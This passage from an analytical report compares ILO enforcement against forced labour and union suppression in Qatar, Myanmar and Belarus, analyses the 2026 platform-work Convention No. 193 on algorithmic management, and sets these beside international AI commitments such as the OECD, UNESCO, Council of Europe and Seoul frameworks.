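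The ILO noted that more workers were obtaining residence permits from a nominal "employer" who guaranteed them no work, a problem the new rules may not solve. These workers are free to look for a job but may have nobody to claim wages from. Recruitment abroad is another gap. *The ILO's Governance of Forced Labour* explains that a state has trouble enforcing its labour law against chains of recruiters that cross borders. Qatar can forbid a local employer to charge workers for a job but has much less power over an agent in the worker's home country.

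The World Cup also gave outsiders a deadline, which has now passed. By late 2023 the tournament's organising committee was winding down, and Migrant-Rights.Org warned that Qatar might go back on its commitments. The reforms lasted at least a year after the tournament, which is some evidence that Qatar didn't adopt them only to look good while hosting, but a year is too short to be sure.

### Myanmar's reform and its reversal

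Myanmar's army had long made villagers carry its supplies and build its roads and camps. An ILO commission of inquiry found in 1998 that this forced labour was widespread and systematic. The military government did not carry out the commission's recommendations, and in June 2000 the Conference used Article 33 for the first time, asking governments, employers and workers to review their relations with Myanmar and make sure they were not helping to sustain forced labour.

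The government slowly began to cooperate. It accepted an ILO liaison officer in 2002 and, in 2007, a procedure that let people complain to that office about forced labour. Much wider change came after the generals handed power to a nominally civilian government in 2011. The new government legalised independent unions, and the ILO lifted its restrictions in 2012 and 2013.

The reforms came more than a decade after the resolution, as part of a political opening with several causes, so the resolution cannot be given most of the credit. Western sanctions also pressed for reform, and the generals may have wanted to depend less on China. The ILO's more specific contribution was to have an office and a working complaints procedure in the country when the opening came, which a government that wanted to reduce forced labour could build on.

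The army retook power in February 2021, and workers soon lost most of what they had gained. After a second commission of inquiry, the Conference used Article 33 again on 5 June 2025, this time over forced labour and freedom of association. ITUC-AP's *ILO invokes Article 33 on Myanmar* cites violent attacks on trade unionists as well as widespread forced labour. Two days after the resolution was adopted, the military authorities called it "politically motivated", according to The Star's *Myanmar junta says UN labour resolution politically motivated* (2025).

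Unions had argued against relying on cooperation like that used in Qatar. ITUC-AP's *Why democracy in Myanmar demands an Article 33 resolution not technical cooperation* maintains that the resolution targets the military and not the country's people. That fairly describes its purpose, but it is hard to put economic pressure on a government without affecting the country's workers. About 450,000 garment workers earn less than $100 a month in factories under martial law, according to IndustriALL's *Workers’ rights advance at 2026 International Labour Conference* (2026). IndustriALL, a global union federation, wants the EU to end Myanmar's trade preferences and brands to make a "responsible exit". Some of these workers would lose their jobs, and if the military can find other sources of money, they might not gain their rights in return.

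The boycott of Uzbek cotton avoided some of this problem because lost sales hurt the state, which ran the harvest using forced labour. Myanmar's garment factories are mostly private, so lost orders hurt workers before they hurt the army.

The follow-up has so far consisted mainly of requests and preparations. In 2026 the ILO again asked its members to review their relations with the military authorities and report back. In June the European Union welcomed work on a confidential system for documenting violations, which was not yet operating. *Myanmar labour union files ILO complaint over junta's tax and remittance demands* (Aung Naing, 2026) reports one of several new complaints, which the country's trade union confederation filed in November 2026 over a rule that makes migrants abroad send 25% of their wages home. The ILO is due to discuss it in February 2027.

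### Belarus and the trade in prisoners

Belarus ratified the two main ILO Conventions on union rights long ago, but it has resisted pressure from the ILO to comply with them for more than twenty years. A commission of inquiry set up in 2003 told the government to let independent unions operate. The EU withdrew trade preferences in 2007 because the government had not complied. Independent unions took part in the mass protests against the 2020 presidential election. Afterwards, the authorities dissolved those unions and jailed dozens of their leaders and activists.

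Scoop's *Belarus* reports that the Governing Body froze all other ILO engagement with Belarus in March 2023. In June the Conference invoked Article 33, with overwhelming support from governments and employers, according to Scoop's *This Year's International Labour Conference (ILC) At The ILO*. The ILO had never before used the article over freedom of association. Employers had fought the experts over the right to strike, but they were willing to act when a government abolished independent unions.

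Belarus has refused almost everything since. Salidarnast's *The ILO Governing Body calls on Belarus to cooperate*, a union account of the Governing Body's meeting in March 2026, reports that the government does not recognise the ILO's special envoy and was still holding 20 union members. One of them, Vatslau Areshka, had effectively gone blind in detention. The Governing Body voted 40 to two, with eight abstentions, to ask Belarus again to admit independent doctors and a three-party mission. A deputy labour minister denied any violations.

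Several union leaders have nonetheless left prison. Aliaksandr Yarashuk, who led the dissolved union confederation and sat on the ILO's Governing Body, was free by November 2025 after three and a half years. IndustriALL's *Fight for jailed Belarusian unionists continues* (2026) reports that he thanked the unions for their support at a demonstration. Their campaign kept attention on his case, but the government has also been bargaining with Washington over prisoners. In September 2026 it released 25 political prisoners in exchange for the US lifting sanctions on two companies, according to Euronews' *Belarus releases 25 political prisoners after US envoy's visit* (2026).

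Human Rights Watch's *Twenty-Five Political Prisoners Released, Deported from Belarus* (2026) reports that Belarus deported those 25 people to Lithuania. Belarus had already expelled Yarashuk, confiscated his passport and stopped his pension. OMCT's *Belarus* counts more than 50 trade unionists who have served their sentences but still live under restrictions. The releases matter a great deal to the prisoners and their families, but they do not give workers in Belarus an independent union. A government that can get sanctions relief by releasing prisoners also has a reason to arrest more people.

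In its June 2026 statement, the European Union acknowledged the release of 250 political prisoners and asked Belarus to restore the banned unions. If the United States had made restoring those unions a condition of lifting sanctions, the government might have refused the deal. The pressure was strong enough to get prisoners freed, and the government lost little by freeing them once it could send them abroad.

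Unions are now trying to get individual countries to act on the resolution. In October 2026 Belarusian and Burmese union leaders met Norway's three-party ILO committee in Oslo to discuss what Norwegian employers, unions and government could do. Article 33 imposes no penalty, so its effect depends on what the 185 other member states decide to do. Bart reports "no fundamental changes" inside Belarus.

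### Conditions that made reform more likely

| | Uzbekistan | Qatar | Myanmar | Belarus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | State-organised forced cotton picking | Employers' control over migrant workers | Forced labour and, since 2021, suppression of unions | Suppression of independent unions |
| ILO procedure | Harvest monitoring | Complaint, then cooperation | Article 33 in 2000 and 2025 | Article 33 in 2023 |
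| Outside pressure | Boycott, US blacklisting | World Cup publicity, unions, human rights groups | Sanctions, unions | Lost EU preferences, sanctions, unions |
| Access for monitors | Private interviews across the country | ILO office in Doha | ILO office and complaints procedure before the coup | Missions and envoy refused |
| Change | Forced share of pickers fell from 14% to about 1% | Sponsorship rules loosened, enforcement disputed | Legal unions and less forced labour after 2011 | Some prisoners freed, unions still banned |
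| Did it last? | Largely, through the 2025 harvest | Laws outlasted the World Cup, with warnings of regression | No | No restoration of union rights |

All four countries faced economic or reputational pressure, so pressure alone cannot explain why two reformed and two did not. The pressure on Uzbekistan had an unusually clear purpose. Buyers wanted one practice to end, independent monitors could tell them whether it had, and the boycott stopped when the buyers were satisfied. Belarus and Myanmar faced sanctions for many reasons, including election fraud and war, and could not expect labour reform alone to get the sanctions lifted.

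Both successes also involved a government that wanted something reform could bring. Uzbekistan's new president wanted investment, and Qatar's rulers wanted a successful tournament. Such governments are much harder to identify before they reform than after. Karimov's government had faced the same boycott for ten years, and few in 2010 could have known that a successor would respond differently.

The political risk that a reform poses to a government may be a better guide to whether outside pressure will work, because outsiders can estimate it in advance. Uzbekistan could replace forced pickers with higher pay and machines, and Qatar could let workers change jobs without putting its rulers at risk. In Belarus and Myanmar, independent unions could organise people against the government, and had done so. Even in the two successful cases, limits on independent organising remained. Uzbek activists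 told the ILO in 2019 that they could monitor the harvest freely but still had trouble registering their organisations, and Qatar does not let migrant workers form unions.

AI commitments will vary in the same way. Having hospitals test diagnostic software threatens nobody in power, but a government that stops using facial recognition against its opponents could weaken its hold on power. A boycott or an offer of technical help is more likely to work in the first case.

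Monitors' access to workers made a difference too, as neighbouring Turkmenistan shows. It also grows cotton, has used the same kind of forced labour, has faced a boycott and a US import ban, and has let in ILO monitors. But in the 2024 harvest the authorities chose what the monitors could see and coached workers to lie to them, according to texfash's *Systemic Forced Labour Still Prevalent in Turkmenistan*. Textile Insights' *Turkmenistan Under Fire Over Forced Labor In Cotton Sector* reports that independent monitors found forced labour still "widespread and systematic" in 2025.

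In Uzbekistan, the ILO's interviewers arrived unannounced and spoke to cotton pickers without officials present, conducting more than 9,000 such interviews for the 2020 harvest. The interviews let the president learn which local officials were ignoring orders, and they gave buyers a reason to believe the results. They did not make the government want to reform, and a government that didn't want to reform would probably have refused them.

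## The 2026 platform work convention: three-party bargaining over automated management

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Conference adopted the Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, No. 193. It is the first ILO Convention with explicit rules on algorithmic management, the use of automated systems to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or dismiss workers. On a delivery app, for example, software may assign orders, set the pay for each one and close workers' accounts. The Convention is also the most direct test so far of whether governments, employers and unions can agree on values for such systems.

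The Convention covers digital labour platforms, which it defines as businesses that use automated decision-making to organise or facilitate paid work for customers. Some of this work is done in person, such as driving, delivery and care, and some is done online, such as data entry. The World Bank estimates that between 154 million and 435 million people do platform work, according to Le Poidevin's Reuters report on the vote.

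### From a walkout to a treaty

In October 2022 the ILO held a three-party meeting of experts on platform work. OnLabor reports that employers strongly opposed the project and that the meeting ended after a late-night walkout and, unusually, without any conclusions. In March 2023 the Governing Body put a new standard on the Conference's agenda, again over the employers' objections, and scheduled the usual two discussions for 2025 and 2026.

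National lawmakers began regulating platform work before the convention was adopted. According to *Realizing Decent Work in the Platform Economy*, an ITCILO training presentation, the ILO's Office knew of fewer than 30 national laws specifically on platform work in 2024 and more than 80 by the spring of 2026.

In June 2025 delegates spent three days debating whether to write a binding Convention. Brasil de Fato's *With strong Brazilian support, ILO decides to create convention* (2025) reports that 65 governments and the workers' group wanted one, while 16 governments and the employers did not. The United States, China and Japan were among the opponents. *Is this a giant leap in the making*, by the international cooperative organisation CICOPA, gives the result as 1,480 votes to 1,064, a 58% majority under the committee's weighted voting.

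That was enough to choose a Convention, but adopting one takes two-thirds of the votes in the full Conference. If the same 81 countries had voted along the same lines there, each with two government votes, one employer vote and one worker vote, the Convention would have received 211 of 324 votes (65%), five short of the number needed. This estimate is rough because it leaves out more than 100 governments, but it suggests that unions had good reason to bargain for employers' votes instead of trying to outvote them.

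The argument over form left little time for anything else. By the end of the 2025 session the committee had covered only about 15% of the text, according to *International Labour Conference 2025* (2025) by the World Employment Confederation, which represents private employment agencies. Delegates had agreed on the definitions, the scope and one clause about automated systems.

The Office sent out a full draft in August 2025. Some respondents asked for a shorter Convention, based on principles and easier to adapt to national conditions. In its next draft, in March 2026, the Office moved much of the detail into an accompanying, non-binding Recommendation. Privacy International's *Joint Civil Society comments on the draft Convention supplemented by a Recommendation* (2026), written with two other groups, warned that this would weaken key protections.

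The committee met again on 1 June 2026. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, explains that the employers' and workers' spokespersons settled some clauses privately, in the presence of the committee's chair. De Stefano, a labour lawyer in Toronto who assisted the workers' group, says these included the clauses on responsible use of automated systems, review of their decisions and deactivation of accounts. Governments had fewer chances to put their views on record.

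The decisive bargaining on several of the clauses most relevant to AI was between employers and unions, without governments. Something similar happened in 1998, when employers and unions agreed on the Declaration while governments were still arguing. Private talks probably made a deal possible, but they left little record of what the two sides meant. The dispute over Convention No. 87 shows how much trouble that can cause later.

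The committee approved the Convention on the night of 11 June but did not finish the Recommendation. Bot Populi, writing from the perspective of the union federation Public Services International, blames sustained delays in the negotiations and says the employers' spokesperson routinely opposed or tried to amend articles that created duties. Leaving the Recommendation unfinished hurt workers because the Office had moved rules out of the Convention, expecting them to go into the Recommendation, and for now they are in neither. According to ITCILO, these rules include specific bans on processing data about workers' private conversations and union membership. The draft Recommendation also asked states to ensure, where appropriate, that workers could decline a task without retaliation.

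### Whether the ILO may regulate software

Employers argued that "regulating technology" lay outside the ILO's mandate. The Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales reports in *New ILO convention recognizes AI as a tool for labor management* (2026) that employers also said such rules could hold back innovation and expose commercial information protected by intellectual property law. The US government was among their supporters. *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers*, an article by MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu for the employers' law firm Littler, describes the objection as a distinction between labour standards, which the ILO may set, and technological standards, which it arguably may not.

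The International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC, 2025) replied in its guide to the August draft that the ILO exists to protect workers and improve their conditions, and that its standards have always addressed gaps in protection. Derechos Digitales argues more concretely that a person who assigns tasks and evaluates performance is managing workers, and that it is hard to see why the same activity stops being management when software does it.

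Bot Populi compares the employers' claim of commercial secrecy with earlier claims by other industries. When reformers wanted to inspect nineteenth-century British factories for child labour, the owners said the factory floor was private property. Asbestos companies said the composition of their products was a trade secret. Governments eventually decided that workers' safety mattered more. The ILO's 1981 safety Convention, for example, gives workers' representatives a right to adequate information on safety and health.

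The unions have the better argument about the mandate. The 1906 treaty against white phosphorus in match-making also regulated a technology because it harmed the people who worked with it. The employers' objection is stronger against the unions' boldest proposals. ITUC wanted a public authority to have access to the source code of each platform's automated systems, and the power to authorise those systems unless a collective agreement covered their effects. Such an authority would in effect license software. According to Bot Populi, a 2025 proposal to show source code to workers and their representatives so angered American employers that they urged their government to stay in the ILO just to oppose it.

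The Convention includes neither power. Employers argued that the ILO should not regulate automated systems, and they lost. But the rules they accepted mostly cover what a platform must tell workers and what it must do after a decision. They do little to regulate software design.

### What survived from the drafts

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) places its duties on states, which must regulate the platforms. The table compares the adopted articles with earlier drafts, as ITUC, Privacy International and ITCILO quote or describe them. The draft wording on personal data is from March 2026, and all other draft wording is from August 2025.

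| Subject | Earlier draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure (Article 13) | Platforms tell workers and their representatives about automated systems that monitor work or generate decisions | Largely unchanged |
| Responsible use (Article 14) | Platforms ensure that their systems do not infringe fundamental rights, with specific harms named | States take "appropriate measures" to ensure "responsible use", consistent with fundamental rights |
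| Explanation (Article 15) | Written, for any decision that affects working conditions or access to work | Written, for "significant" decisions that adversely affect working arrangements and access to work |
| Review (Article 15) | "Human review" | "A review", "as appropriate", with "appropriate human involvement" |
| Personal data (Article 16) | Processing only as far as strictly necessary for the work | Processing for "the legitimate purpose" of collection, plus a right to request access, correction and erasure |
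| Deactivation (Article 17) | Not on discriminatory or "unjustified" grounds | Not on discriminatory or "unlawful" grounds |

Of the clauses on automated systems, the disclosure requirement survived the negotiations best. It was the only one the full committee had agreed in 2025, and it costs companies the least to follow. States must require platforms to inform both employed and self-employed workers, and the clause does not limit this duty to what is "appropriate". But platforms have to give the information only before someone starts work. Privacy International and its partners had asked for new information whenever the system changed, and for a public register of the systems in use.

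Article 13 also does not require a platform to explain how its software reaches a decision. Spain already goes further. According to Bot Populi, its Riders' Law requires employers to tell workers' representatives the parameters, rules and instructions on which their algorithms are based.

The clause on responsible use was weakened more. The August draft would have required states to make platforms ensure that their systems did not infringe workers' rights, and it specifically mentioned discrimination and harm to health. Labour Review's article-by-article assessment, *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour*, counts the change as a loss because it moves responsibility from platforms to governments.

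De Stefano is more hopeful and reads Article 14 as a principle of "decent work by design", similar to the data protection principle that engineers should build privacy into a system from the start. On this reading, a platform would have to consider safety, discrimination and union rights before releasing software that allocates jobs. This would be a sensible way for a government to apply the article, but the text does not mention design, so a government that did much less could also claim to have taken appropriate measures.

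Some of the smaller changes to Article 15 may matter as much. The August draft covered decisions affecting "working conditions", which clearly include pay. The new phrase, "working arrangements", is less familiar, and a company that cut a driver's rate per kilometre might argue that the driver's arrangements had not changed. The article also applies only to decisions that an automated system generates. If software recommends closing an account and an employee clicks "approve", the company could say that a person made the decision, so the driver has no right to an explanation under the Convention.

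### What counts as human involvement

The drafts provided for human review, while the treaty provides for a review and, in a separate paragraph, "appropriate human involvement". De Stefano argues that the review must still be meaningful, with a person who can examine the facts, consider the worker's explanation and reverse the outcome. Rerunning the same data through the same software would not be enough.

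De Stefano is surely right that a fully automated check would break the rule, because the paragraph on human involvement would otherwise have no purpose. It is less clear how much the person must do. Someone who glances at a screen for ten seconds is involved in a sense. The drafting history also counts somewhat against a demanding interpretation, since the negotiators had the words "human review" in front of them and chose looser wording. They may have had another reason for the change, but the talks were private.

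The ILO's supervisors will probably have to decide what the phrase requires once states start reporting on the Convention. Employers could then object, as they did over the right to strike, that the experts are adding a rule the Conference never adopted.

The article on personal data is harder to judge. Labour Review suggests that the clause may have improved slightly during the negotiations. Workers gained a right to request their data and have it corrected or erased. Privacy International and its partners had found no right of access in the March draft. But that draft would have allowed only processing that was strictly necessary for the work. Without that limit, a company can usually describe a legitimate purpose for collecting data, such as preventing fraud, and may then collect more than it needs. The adopted text forbids later uses that conflict with rights in the Convention. In De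 Stefano's example, a platform could not use workers' data to predict who might join a union.

### A driver loses an account

Suppose a driver works through a ride-hailing app in a country that has ratified the Convention and put it into national law. The app's software closes the driver's account because it has recorded 14 cancelled trips in one week, and the company's limit is ten. Passengers cancelled nine of those trips, but the software counted all 14 against the driver. The company also holds back $180 in fares.

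Before the driver's first trip, the company should have disclosed that software monitors cancellations and can close accounts. It did not have to disclose the limit of ten.

The driver can now ask for a written explanation. The company must provide it "without unreasonable delay", but the Convention sets no deadline and lets the company keep the account closed in the meantime. Privacy International and its partners had asked for notice before any deactivation, an automatic explanation, and a rule that the account stays open until a person has reviewed the case. The Convention contains none of these, so a driver who depends on the app could lose weeks of income over a mistake.

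If the explanation mentions only "excessive cancellations", the driver can request the trip records under Article 16 and ask the company to correct them. This may be the most useful right in the example, because the records should show who cancelled each trip.

The driver can also ask for a review of the closure and the missing $180. An employee with access to the records and authority to reopen the account could fix the problem in minutes. But if the employee is only allowed to confirm that the software counted 14 cancellations, the review would not help the driver, and the company could still claim that a human was involved.

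If the company refuses to reopen the account, the driver's case depends on the word "unlawful" in Article 17. Under the drafts, the driver could have argued that closing an account over other people's cancellations was unjustified. Under the adopted text, the test is whether the grounds were discriminatory or unlawful, and a counting error is not obviously either. De Stefano argues that "unlawful" includes breaches of general legal principles such as good faith, which would cover groundless or arbitrary deactivations. That argument may persuade a court where contract law contains a strong duty of good faith. The driver would have a much weaker claim in a country whose law lets a company end the contract at any time without giving a reason.

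Labour Review says Article 17 makes the platform responsible for justifying a deactivation. Article 17 does not specify who must prove what, so that too would depend on national law.

The driver should have access to fair dispute resolution under Article 21 and to an effective remedy. But the company may refuse to disclose how it set the limit or how its software identifies fraud. Article 24 requires states to take "appropriate measures to protect commercially sensitive information" belonging to platforms. Derechos Digitales criticises the clause because it does not require governments to weigh secrecy against workers' rights or to ask whether the secrecy is necessary. The clause does not cancel the right to an explanation, and a court could read the two together, but companies can still cite it whenever a worker asks how a decision was made.

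Even this limited set of rights would improve on what many drivers have now. A platform may be able to close an account without telling the driver anything, and self-employed drivers often cannot use the laws that protect employees from unfair dismissal.

### 406 votes to eight

The Conference adopted the Convention by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to De Stefano, Le Poidevin and Labour Review. MacDonald and colleagues give 38 abstentions, which is probably a mistake. They also say that eight countries voted against it, but delegates vote individually.

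Abstentions do not count as votes cast, so the Convention won 98% of votes cast (406 of 414). It needed 276 votes and received 130 more than that. Even if every abstaining delegate had voted no, it would have passed with 90%. The 1998 Declaration, by comparison, came within nine votes of failing for lack of a quorum.

The United States and New Zealand were the only governments to vote against the convention. If both cast all their votes, those four votes made up half of the opposition. The American delegate, Lorenzo Riboni, objected to a prescriptive, binding treaty in a fast-changing part of the economy, and told the Conference that "overly rigid rules hinder innovation and harm workers that they intend to help".

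The clauses on automated systems are hard to call rigid, because they repeatedly ask only for what is appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that, during the first round of talks, some negotiators repeatedly proposed another source of flexibility, the phrase "in accordance with national law and practice". The phrase appears in the adopted article on terms and conditions but not in the articles on automated systems, data or deactivation. States can also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where special problems arise, if they consult employers and workers and report their reasons.

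Riboni's concern about speed is more reasonable. ITUC proposed a faster procedure for amending parts of the Convention as technology changed, but the adopted text does not include one. If the rules become outdated, the Conference will have to negotiate a revision through the ordinary procedure, and a state that has ratified cannot withdraw until ten years after the Convention comes into force. The vague wording partly makes up for this, since "automated systems" can cover software invented after 2026.

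Sources disagree about which governments abstained. RIPESS (2026), a network for the social and solidarity economy, lists eleven:

- Germany, the United Kingdom and Russia
- Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Panama and Paraguay
- Bangladesh, India and Libya

The listed governments have two votes each, so they would account for 22 of the 36 abstentions. Employer or worker delegates would account for most of the others. The list seems careful, since RIPESS refers readers to the full vote count and Derechos Digitales names the same five Latin American governments. Le Poidevin also reports that Britain and India abstained but places Germany among the supporters, a conflict that remains unresolved.

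China and Japan voted in favour, a year after opposing a binding treaty, while Chile, which Brazil's representative had named as an ally in 2025, abstained on the final text. China's vote is significant because so many platform workers and AI developers are Chinese. But it is weak evidence that China will ratify, because Article 3 requires states to respect freedom of association in the platform economy, and China has ratified neither of the main treaties on unions.

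Most employers voted yes as well, according to Bot Populi. Employers had resisted the project in 2022, 2023 and 2025, and what they gained in June probably explains much of their change of position. Besides the looser clauses on automated systems, they won a provision requiring states only to "give consideration" to extending minimum-wage protection to self-employed workers, who make up the majority on these platforms.

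The Convention requires states to classify workers correctly, based mainly on the facts of the work, but a worker correctly classified as self-employed may still earn less than the minimum wage. News coverage sometimes overstated the result. Le Poidevin, for example, writes that under the agreement platforms can no longer use contractor status to sidestep the minimum wage. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls the Convention "a major step", which is a fairer description.

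### Ratification and the workers left out

The Convention binds nobody yet. It needs two states to ratify it, followed by the usual twelve-month wait, so it could not have taken effect before June 2027 even if both had ratified on the day of the vote. MacDonald and colleagues expect dozens of countries to ratify, including members of the European Union, which already has its own directive on platform work. They think American ratification is unlikely, though the US government must still submit the text to its national authorities.

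Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* points out that the risks of automated management are not exclusive to platform work. A warehouse may use similar software to set targets and recommend dismissals, but its employees have no rights under this Convention unless they work through a platform. Other labour laws may protect them, but will not necessarily entitle them to know how the software affects their work. The safety law in the Australian state of New South Wales is broader. According to Bot Populi, it now covers the risks of digital work systems for all workers and helps union safety representatives inspect those systems when they suspect a breach.

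The ILO's leadership wants the organisation to deal with AI more broadly. The Director-General, Gilbert Houngbo, presented a report to the same Conference, *A Moment of Choice: Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Decent Work*. According to the ILO's *International Labour Conference ends with adoption of the first Convention* (2026), he stressed the need for international cooperation so that all countries, enterprises and workers have a fair chance to benefit from AI. Few governments would disagree with that aim, and the report does not commit them to anything. IndustriALL sees Convention No. 193 as a precedent for the wider debate on AI at work. It is a precedent for disclosure and some form of review, but employers who fought those rules on platforms will probably resist extending them to every workplace.

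Unions will also need people who can use the new rights. Spain's law gives workers' representatives more information about algorithms than the Convention does, but Bot Populi reports that they have made little use of it because neither the unions nor the labour inspectorate has the skills for such complex systems.

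## Existing AI commitments compared with labour standards

Convention No. 193 deals with one kind of work, but several agreements on AI values apply to almost every use of the technology. Nearly every government and many of the leading developers support at least one of them. Their principles are about as general as those of the 1998 Declaration. But few of them appoint anyone to check whether signatories have kept their commitments, and none lets a union or a member of the public complain to an international body.

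### What governments and companies have promised

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024, when they had 47 adherents, including the European Union. The document contains five principles, on subjects such as transparency and accountability, and five recommendations on national policy. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a longer Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021 with the support of all 193 of its members at the time. The United States was not then a member. It rejoined in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

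Companies made their own promises around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twenty, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, eventually signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

The United Nations has created forums to discuss AI but no rules. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists the General Assembly resolution that created an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. The panel has 40 experts, who summarise the evidence without prescribing policy. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The resolution set the dialogue's first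 meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

The newest promises are also the least documented. In September 2026, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. In its account, quoted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

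The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has produced the only treaty in the group.

| | ILO Convention | OECD Principles | UNESCO Recommendation | Council of Europe convention | Seoul commitments | UN panel and dialogue | US–China statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who negotiated? | Governments, employers, workers | Governments, advised by experts | Governments, from an expert draft | Governments, with outside observers | Host governments and companies | Governments | Two governments |
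| Who voted? | All three groups | Governments | Governments | Governments | Nobody; companies signed | Governments | Nobody |
| What is the promise? | Specific duties on one subject | Trustworthy AI and policies to support it | Ethical principles and policy measures | AI consistent with human rights and democracy | Published risk limits | Evidence and discussion | Human control of AI |
| Does it bind? | States that ratify | No | No | States that ratify, once in force | No | No | No |
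| Who reports? | Governments | Governments, through the OECD | Governments | Governments | Companies | The panel, on the science | Nobody |
| Who checks? | Independent jurists, then a three-party committee | An OECD committee | UNESCO, mainly from governments' reports | The member states together | No official body | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who may complain internationally? | Unions, employers, states, delegates | Nobody | Nobody | Other member states | Nobody | Nobody | Either government |
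| Who interprets? | International Court of Justice; experts in practice | Governments | Governments | The member states | Each company | Not applicable | Each government |
| What follows a breach? | Public examination, very rarely Article 33 | Nothing specified | Nothing specified | Talks between members | Nothing specified | Not applicable | Nothing specified |

### A treaty with one ratification

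The Council of Europe opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). But by late October, the Dutch government's treaty database showed only one ratification, from the European Union on 15 May 2026 (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

The treaty needs five ratifications to come into force, at least three of them from the Council's member states, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Fifteen of the other signatories, including the United Kingdom and San Marino, are members and could supply the rest if their parliaments agreed. The treaty takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so it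 cannot be in force before 2027. An ILO Convention needs only two ratifications, but takes effect a year after the second.

The United States signed on the first day but has not ratified, and China has not signed. The countries that matter most are therefore not parties, as with Convention No. 87.

Each state can also decide how far the treaty covers companies. Under Article 3, a state may apply the treaty's main obligations to private businesses or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks they create. Norway has declared that it will apply the obligations to private actors. Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures, without specifying them. The EU has declared that it will meet the obligations mainly through its AI Act of 2024. A Norwegian company and a Ukrainian one could therefore face very different duties under the same treaty.

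This resembles the ILO's flexibility clauses, which also require a state to declare the option it has chosen, but the two differ in who approved the option. BABL AI reports that the Council's 46 members, the EU and 11 other countries negotiated the convention, while industry, academics and civil society took part as observers. At the ILO, workers' delegates could have voted on whether to let governments treat companies more lightly.

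The EU's declaration also shows how the treaty's effect could later be overestimated. The EU passed the AI Act almost two years before it ratified the treaty. A researcher who compared the treaty's first members with other countries would find that the members regulated AI more strictly, and could easily mistake the earlier law for an effect of the treaty.

### Precise promises and binding ones

Some non-binding texts contain firmer rules than the Council of Europe's convention, which is a binding treaty. UNESCO's Recommendation states that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The convention has no such prohibition and only requires each state to "assess the need" for a ban on uses that the state itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could fully comply by assessing the need and deciding each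 time that no ban was necessary.

UNESCO's rule against mass surveillance may have won universal support because governments expected to interpret it for themselves. The Recommendation does not define the term, so a government with cameras on every street can describe them as ordinary policing. Delegates also left "activities" undefined in the ILO's Convention No. 87, but ILO supervisors eventually had to decide what the word covered, and UNESCO has nobody in that role.

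The transparency commitments are similarly loose. The convention requires states to "seek to ensure", "as appropriate for the context", that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and not a human. The OECD's Principles call for plain information about the sources of a system's data "where feasible and useful". A developer can decide with little effort that it has met both. For its models o3 and o4-mini, for example, OpenAI disclosed that the training data included publicly available information, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI developers on what they disclose, gave that description zero for explaining how the company acquired its data.

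The score shows how much an assessment depends on who judges. OpenAI's statement was true and gave readers some information, which would have satisfied a judge who asked for nothing more. The score is not evidence that OpenAI broke a promise, because the index sets its own standard and the OECD's Principles bind no company.

At the OECD, one advisory committee represents unions and another represents business, but neither has a vote. Unions also cannot file a complaint when a government ignores the AI Principles, which have no complaints procedure. This is a matter of choice, because the OECD does have a procedure for its guidelines on multinational companies. Under those guidelines, a union can take a company to a national office, which offers to mediate. Some disputes about AI might fall under them.

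### Whether the promises changed conduct

The Seoul commitments are easier to test than most because they set a deadline. Companies were to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in its 2025 survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All twelve had signed in Seoul, so three-fifths of the signatories had published a framework, which was the easiest of their commitments to verify.

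Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit, so the commitments cannot explain those. Several of the other nine companies published theirs in the weeks before the Paris deadline, which is good evidence that the commitments affected at least what companies wrote down.

It is much harder to tell whether a framework has changed how a company develops its models. Each company sets its own limits and decides whether it has reached them. Companies have also agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to judge the risks, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

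*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) examined an earlier set of promises more thoroughly, scoring 16 companies on the pledges they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. The average company earned about half the available points. The average was only 17% for protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model. However, the study scored what companies had made public, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences. A low score can therefore mean either that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without disclosing it.

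Companies can also report under a framework the OECD runs for the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, a set of voluntary rules for AI developers. The answers are public, which helps, but the companies write them. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* includes one organisation's reply that it uses incident reports to identify risks and combines quantitative with qualitative measures, which almost any developer could write. Governments also report on themselves to the ILO, but unions and employers can comment on those reports.

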